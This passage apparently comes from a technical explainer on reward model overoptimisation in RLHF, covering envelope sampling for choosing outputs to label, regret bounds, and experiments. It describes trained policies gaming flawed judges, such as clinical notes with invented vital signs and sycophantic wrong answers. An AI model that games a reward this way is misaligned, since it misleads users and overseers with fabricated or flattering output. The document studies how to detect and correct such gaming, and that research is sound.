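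Training can also exploit errors that initially cancelled out. In the earlier example with calibrated scores of 0.4 and 0.8, the mean residual was zero. Suppose training shifts the policy's outputs from an even split between those scores to 10% at 0.4 and 90% at 0.8. The average calibrated score rises from 0.60 to 0.76, but the average label rises only to 0.68. An audit before training would have found no bias in the average, however many labels it used.

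Subtracting the new bias of 0.08 from every score would correct the reported average but leave the optimal policy unchanged. The developer has to find out which responses the judge overrates, and an average can't show that.

Rare failures are even harder to catch. If one response in 1,000 is harmful and the judge scores it 1 instead of 0, the mean residual is only −0.001, and a random sample of 800 responses has a 45% chance of containing no such failure.

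## Choosing which outputs people should label before training

A random sample of outputs for people to label often misses the rare ones that a judge overrates and that training then makes common. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which chooses outputs more likely to expose these errors. The developer first trains a trial policy on the uncorrected judge to see which outputs training favours, and asks people to label a selection of that policy's outputs. The developer then uses those labels to correct the judge, goes back to the original policy and trains it on the corrected judge.

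Errors among highly scored outputs matter most, because training moves the policy towards those outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for this effect. Suppose the reference policy's true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β = 20. Training on a perfect reward model raises the average true reward from 0.50 to 0.95. A reward model that reverses the order of the worse half of the outputs gives the same average, but reversing the better half instead raises it to only 0.55.

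### What the labels have to cover

The regret bound shows what the labels need to achieve. Let Δ = h − r be the error that remains after the developer has corrected the judge. The reward r + tΔ moves from the corrected judge to the true reward as t goes from 0 to 1, and p_t is the optimal policy for it. The regret is then exactly

regret = β ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_t(Δ) dt

where Var_t is the variance under p_t. Nobody can measure these variances, since p_t depends on the unknown true reward. But suppose that no p_t makes any output more than C times as likely as it is in the distribution q that supplies the labels. Each variance is then at most C times the variance under q. The integral of 1 − t is 1/2, so

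regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_q(Δ)

The variance measures how well the correction worked on the kind of outputs people labelled. The coverage factor C limits how much worse the correction can be on the outputs training produces. A larger β makes any remaining error more harmful.

In the three-response example from the start, with β = 4, labelling the reference policy's outputs gave a coverage factor of 854. If people instead label mediocre, good and bad responses equally often, the factor can't exceed 3, because each response gets a third of the labels and no policy can give a response more than 100% of the time. If the correction then reduces the variance of the error to 0.01 on this evenly split distribution, the regret is at most 2 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.06. When people label the reference policy's outputs, the same variance allows an error of 3.2 on the bad response, enough to make it 17% of the trained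 policy's output.

Limiting the KL divergence doesn't keep the coverage factor small. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out that a policy with a bounded KL can still make some outputs exponentially more likely.

### The envelope distribution

A developer can't calculate C without knowing the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that both the true reward and the corrected judge lie close to the original judge, and they consider every reward that does. For each output y, let g(y) be the highest probability that training on any of these rewards could give it. The worst possible coverage factor is then the largest value of g(y)/q(y). The envelope distribution makes the labelling probability proportional to g:

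q*(y) = g(y) / G

where G is the sum of g(y) over all outputs. Under q*, the ratio g(y)/q*(y) is G for every output. Any other distribution must give some output a lower probability than q* does, since both sum to 1, and for that output the ratio is above G. No other distribution can therefore have a smaller worst-case coverage factor. The information theorist Yuri Shtarkov proved this in 1987 for a problem in data compression.

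To calculate g, the developer has to say what "close" means. Write p_j for the policy trained on the original judge. The assumption is that the difference between any of these rewards and the judge has a standard deviation of at most M over the outputs of p_j, and a range of at most S. The surest way to make one output common is to raise its reward alone, by as much as these limits allow. If s = p_j(y), that gives

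σ = min{ M/√(s(1 − s)), S }

g(y) = s / [s + (1 − s) exp(−βσ)]

In the three-response example, M = 2 and S = 4 are wide enough to include the true reward. With these values, g is almost exactly 1 for all three kinds of response, and the envelope splits the labels evenly among them, even though p_j produces mediocre responses only 0.3% of the time.

The developer can sample from the envelope by rejection. This means drawing outputs from p_j and keeping each one with probability

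exp(−βS) × g(y)/p_j(y)

Outputs that p_j often produces are less likely to pass, so those that remain are more varied. The calculation needs only p_j(y), which can be computed from a language model. But if βS is large, almost nothing passes. In two simulations with only five possible outputs, accepting one output would have taken an average of 240,000 draws in the first and 13 million in the second. Dandapanthula and colleagues also show how to train a policy to produce envelope samples directly, by adding a bonus for outputs that p_j rarely produces. This training method worked in simulations small enough to list every output, but they haven't demonstrated it for a language model.

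The assumption that the true reward is close to the judge's scores is hard to check. The suggested value for M is the typical gap between the judge and the true reward on outputs from p_j, but measuring that gap takes human labels. In the simulations, both limits were set using the true reward. If a developer sets S too low, a badly overrated output can fall outside the assumed range, and the guarantee no longer applies.

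The envelope is also optimal only for a loose upper bound on regret. To compare labelling distributions before anyone collects labels, the theory replaces the variance of the remaining error with its largest possible value, S². In the three-response example, the resulting bound is 2 × 3 × 16 = 96, while the regret without any correction is 2.9. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether envelope labels help in practice.

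### How many labels it takes to find rare errors

A simplified case shows how much the choice of outputs can matter. One good output is worth 0, and K bad outputs are worth −1 each. The judge scores the good output correctly but gives each bad one a positive score γ. The reference policy produces a bad output with probability ε, split evenly among the K. Each label corrects the judge's score only for the output that was labeled.

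Suppose K = 100, ε = 1%, γ = 2 and β = 4. Without labels, training raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 97%. Even if people label 95 of the 100 bad outputs, the other five make up 60% of the trained policy's output, because training concentrates on the errors that remain.

The developer thus has to find every bad output. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a draw from the reference policy, so finding all 100 takes about 52,000 labels on average. A wide enough envelope samples the 101 outputs almost evenly, which reduces the average to about 520. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed grows like (K/ε) log K for the reference policy and like K log K for the envelope, and that no other distribution can improve on K log K by more than a constant factor. That limit assumes independent draws, many of which are repeats. A developer who removes duplicates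 before labeling would need only about 100 labels.

Some labels also go to harmless rare outputs, because the envelope can't distinguish them from harmful ones. In a simulation with four bad outputs that the judge overrated to different degrees, 16 envelope labels removed over 90% of the regret when there was one good output. With 13 good outputs, this took 64 labels. A language model has an enormous number of harmless rare outputs, so correcting its judge is practical only if each label also corrects the scores of similar outputs.

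### Eight labelled clinical notes

The main experiment tested that kind of correction. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors talking with patients. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each note for completeness on nine elements, including vital signs, but didn't check whether the information was true. It gave 18 out of 18 points to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other invented readings, although the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked normal.

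GPT-5.6 Terra, in place of physicians, labelled eight notes taken either from the original policy or from the envelope. It rated their quality from 0 to 1 and counted the invented readings. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared these labels with the judge's scores and rewrote the judge's grading instructions. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train the original policy three times with each corrected judge. The table gives the results after 128 updates.

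| Policy | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Completeness, by the original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary labels | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Judge corrected with envelope labels | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

With ordinary labels, training made the notes look more complete but lowered their quality. Envelope labels prevented this, though quality barely rose above its starting point. The two differed in quality by 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). The size of the effect on invented readings is much less certain. One of the three training runs produced 26 of the 38 notes behind the 19.8% figure (interval 4.7% to 42.2%).

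The rewritten instructions from one of the runs suggest that the labels made a difference because the ordinary ones revealed the problem of invented vital signs but not how serious it would become. Both versions of the instructions warned against inventing vital signs. The version based on ordinary labels normally limited an element with a false claim to 1 point out of 2, but gave 0 to a note with no vital signs, so a note could still gain by inventing them. The version based on envelope labels gave 0 for any fabricated set of readings.

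GPT-5.6 Terra may not judge notes as physicians would. Chiranthan (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, found that common automated evaluations treat anything not stated in the transcript as a hallucination, even a legitimate clinical inference. The average hallucination rate was 35% by that standard, but 9% when the evaluation allowed for clinical reasoning. Physicians might therefore disagree with some of the quality scores. They would be less likely to accept a blood pressure that nobody mentioned as a legitimate inference, so the result for vital signs is probably more reliable than the quality scores.

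A further comparison raises doubts about how much the envelope itself contributed. The researchers also labelled plain samples from p_j, the policy trained on the original judge, without the rejection step. These are the results after 64 updates:

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.589 | 29 of 192 | 6.7 |
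| Policy trained on the original judge | 0.680 | 1 of 192 | 3.6 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 of 192 | 4.6 |

Plain sampling did at least as well as the envelope method. To limit rejections, the researchers had set S so that about 80% of samples would pass, and over three runs the two methods agreed on 17 of 24 notes. Nearly all the benefit in this experiment came from first training against the flawed judge and then labelling the resulting outputs.

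### A test with two possible answers

In the other experiment, the researchers avoided the uncertainty of real training by calculating the optimal policy directly from the formula, at β = 4, for 58 trivia questions with verified answers. Qwen3.8-27B answered each question after a user said they tentatively believed a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. The same model was the judge, told to reward agreement with the user even when the user was wrong. Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer with the true reward.

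| Policy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 3.1% |
| Trained on the original judge | 37.7% |
| After 256 labels on the original policy's answers | 33.5% |
| After 256 labels on answers from the policy trained on the judge | 4.8% |
| After 256 envelope labels | 2.1% |

The original policy gave the correct answer 97% of the time, so nearly all the ordinary labels went to answers the judge hadn't overrated. The envelope gave the wrong answer about half the time. Collecting a label for every answer took 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original policy, close to what the theory predicts.

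However, the 58 questions have only two possible answers each, so a developer could label all 116, which would reduce the error to 0.06%. The labels also didn't generalise from one question to another, so the number needed grew with the number of questions. On four separate sets of questions, between 4 and 5 envelope labels per question reduced wrong answers to about 2%. At 4.4 labels per question, correcting a judge on the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning would take about 136,000 labels, even if each prompt had only two possible answers. The experiment shows that ordinary labels can miss an error, but it gives little evidence about how many labels it would take to find one in open-ended text.

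### Repeated rounds of labelling

A policy's outputs change as it trains, so the usual approach is to collect new comparisons on its current responses, refit the reward model and train again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy gave two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model compared them, and a 70-million-parameter reward model was trained on these comparisons.

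The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level of about zero once the KL passed roughly 200, but in the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever the settings. Training the reward model on the labels from every round worked best. Training on only the newest 1,000 labels also did much better than the first round, so the improvement didn't come just from more data.

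Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. That policy's responses had lost much of their variety, so even a better reward model had few different responses to score. A developer who discovers overoptimisation may therefore need to discard the trained policy as well as correct the reward model.

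A second round that restarts from the original policy is nearly the same as labelling plain samples from p_j, so the clinical results for those samples are also evidence for ordinary relabelling. Envelope sampling should do better when the judge overrates several rare outputs to different degrees. In one simulation by Dandapanthula and colleagues, the judge gave four bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The policy trained on this judge produced almost nothing but the output scored 8, and 64 labels on the policy's outputs left the regret above 3.4, while 64 envelope labels brought it below 0.2. Repeated rounds of relabelling would probably find the four errors one after another, but each round would need another training run.

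Dandapanthula and colleagues say that repeated rounds of relabelling take a lot of labour and time. Their method needs one batch of labels and two training runs, because it has to train a policy against the flawed judge to find out which outputs to label. They didn't compare it with several rounds of relabelling. A single correction can also introduce new errors. In the clinical experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote all the grading instructions each time, and checking whether training would exploit the new instructions requires labelling the new policy's outputs.

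*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter rounds, updating both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predicted which response in each pair would win, and the system requested a label for the pair on which their predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the win rate that ordinary RLHF reached with 200,000. The projected thousandfold reduction in labels at a million comparisons is an extrapolation from these results.

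In that study, a larger reward model supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, and it produced them immediately. With human raters, 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 would mean pausing training more than 300 times to wait for labels. Choosing pairs by disagreement also finds only errors that the reward model is unsure about. If all hundred networks overrate the same rare response by the same amount, their predictions agree, so the method doesn't flag that response for labeling. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) adds another criterion, whether a good policy is likely to reach the situation. This avoids labeling uncertain cases that hardly matter, but it still depends on how well the reward model's uncertainty predicts its errors.

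Another approach replaces the human labels with a language model that checks for exploitation of the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the model reads the policy's responses during training, describes any new trick that seems to be raising the reward, and turns the description into a penalty for later updates. This can keep pace with training, which people can't, but it only works for tricks the model detects. The model could easily detect invented vital signs by comparing a note with its transcript, but a plausible diagnosis that only a specialist would question is much harder to detect.
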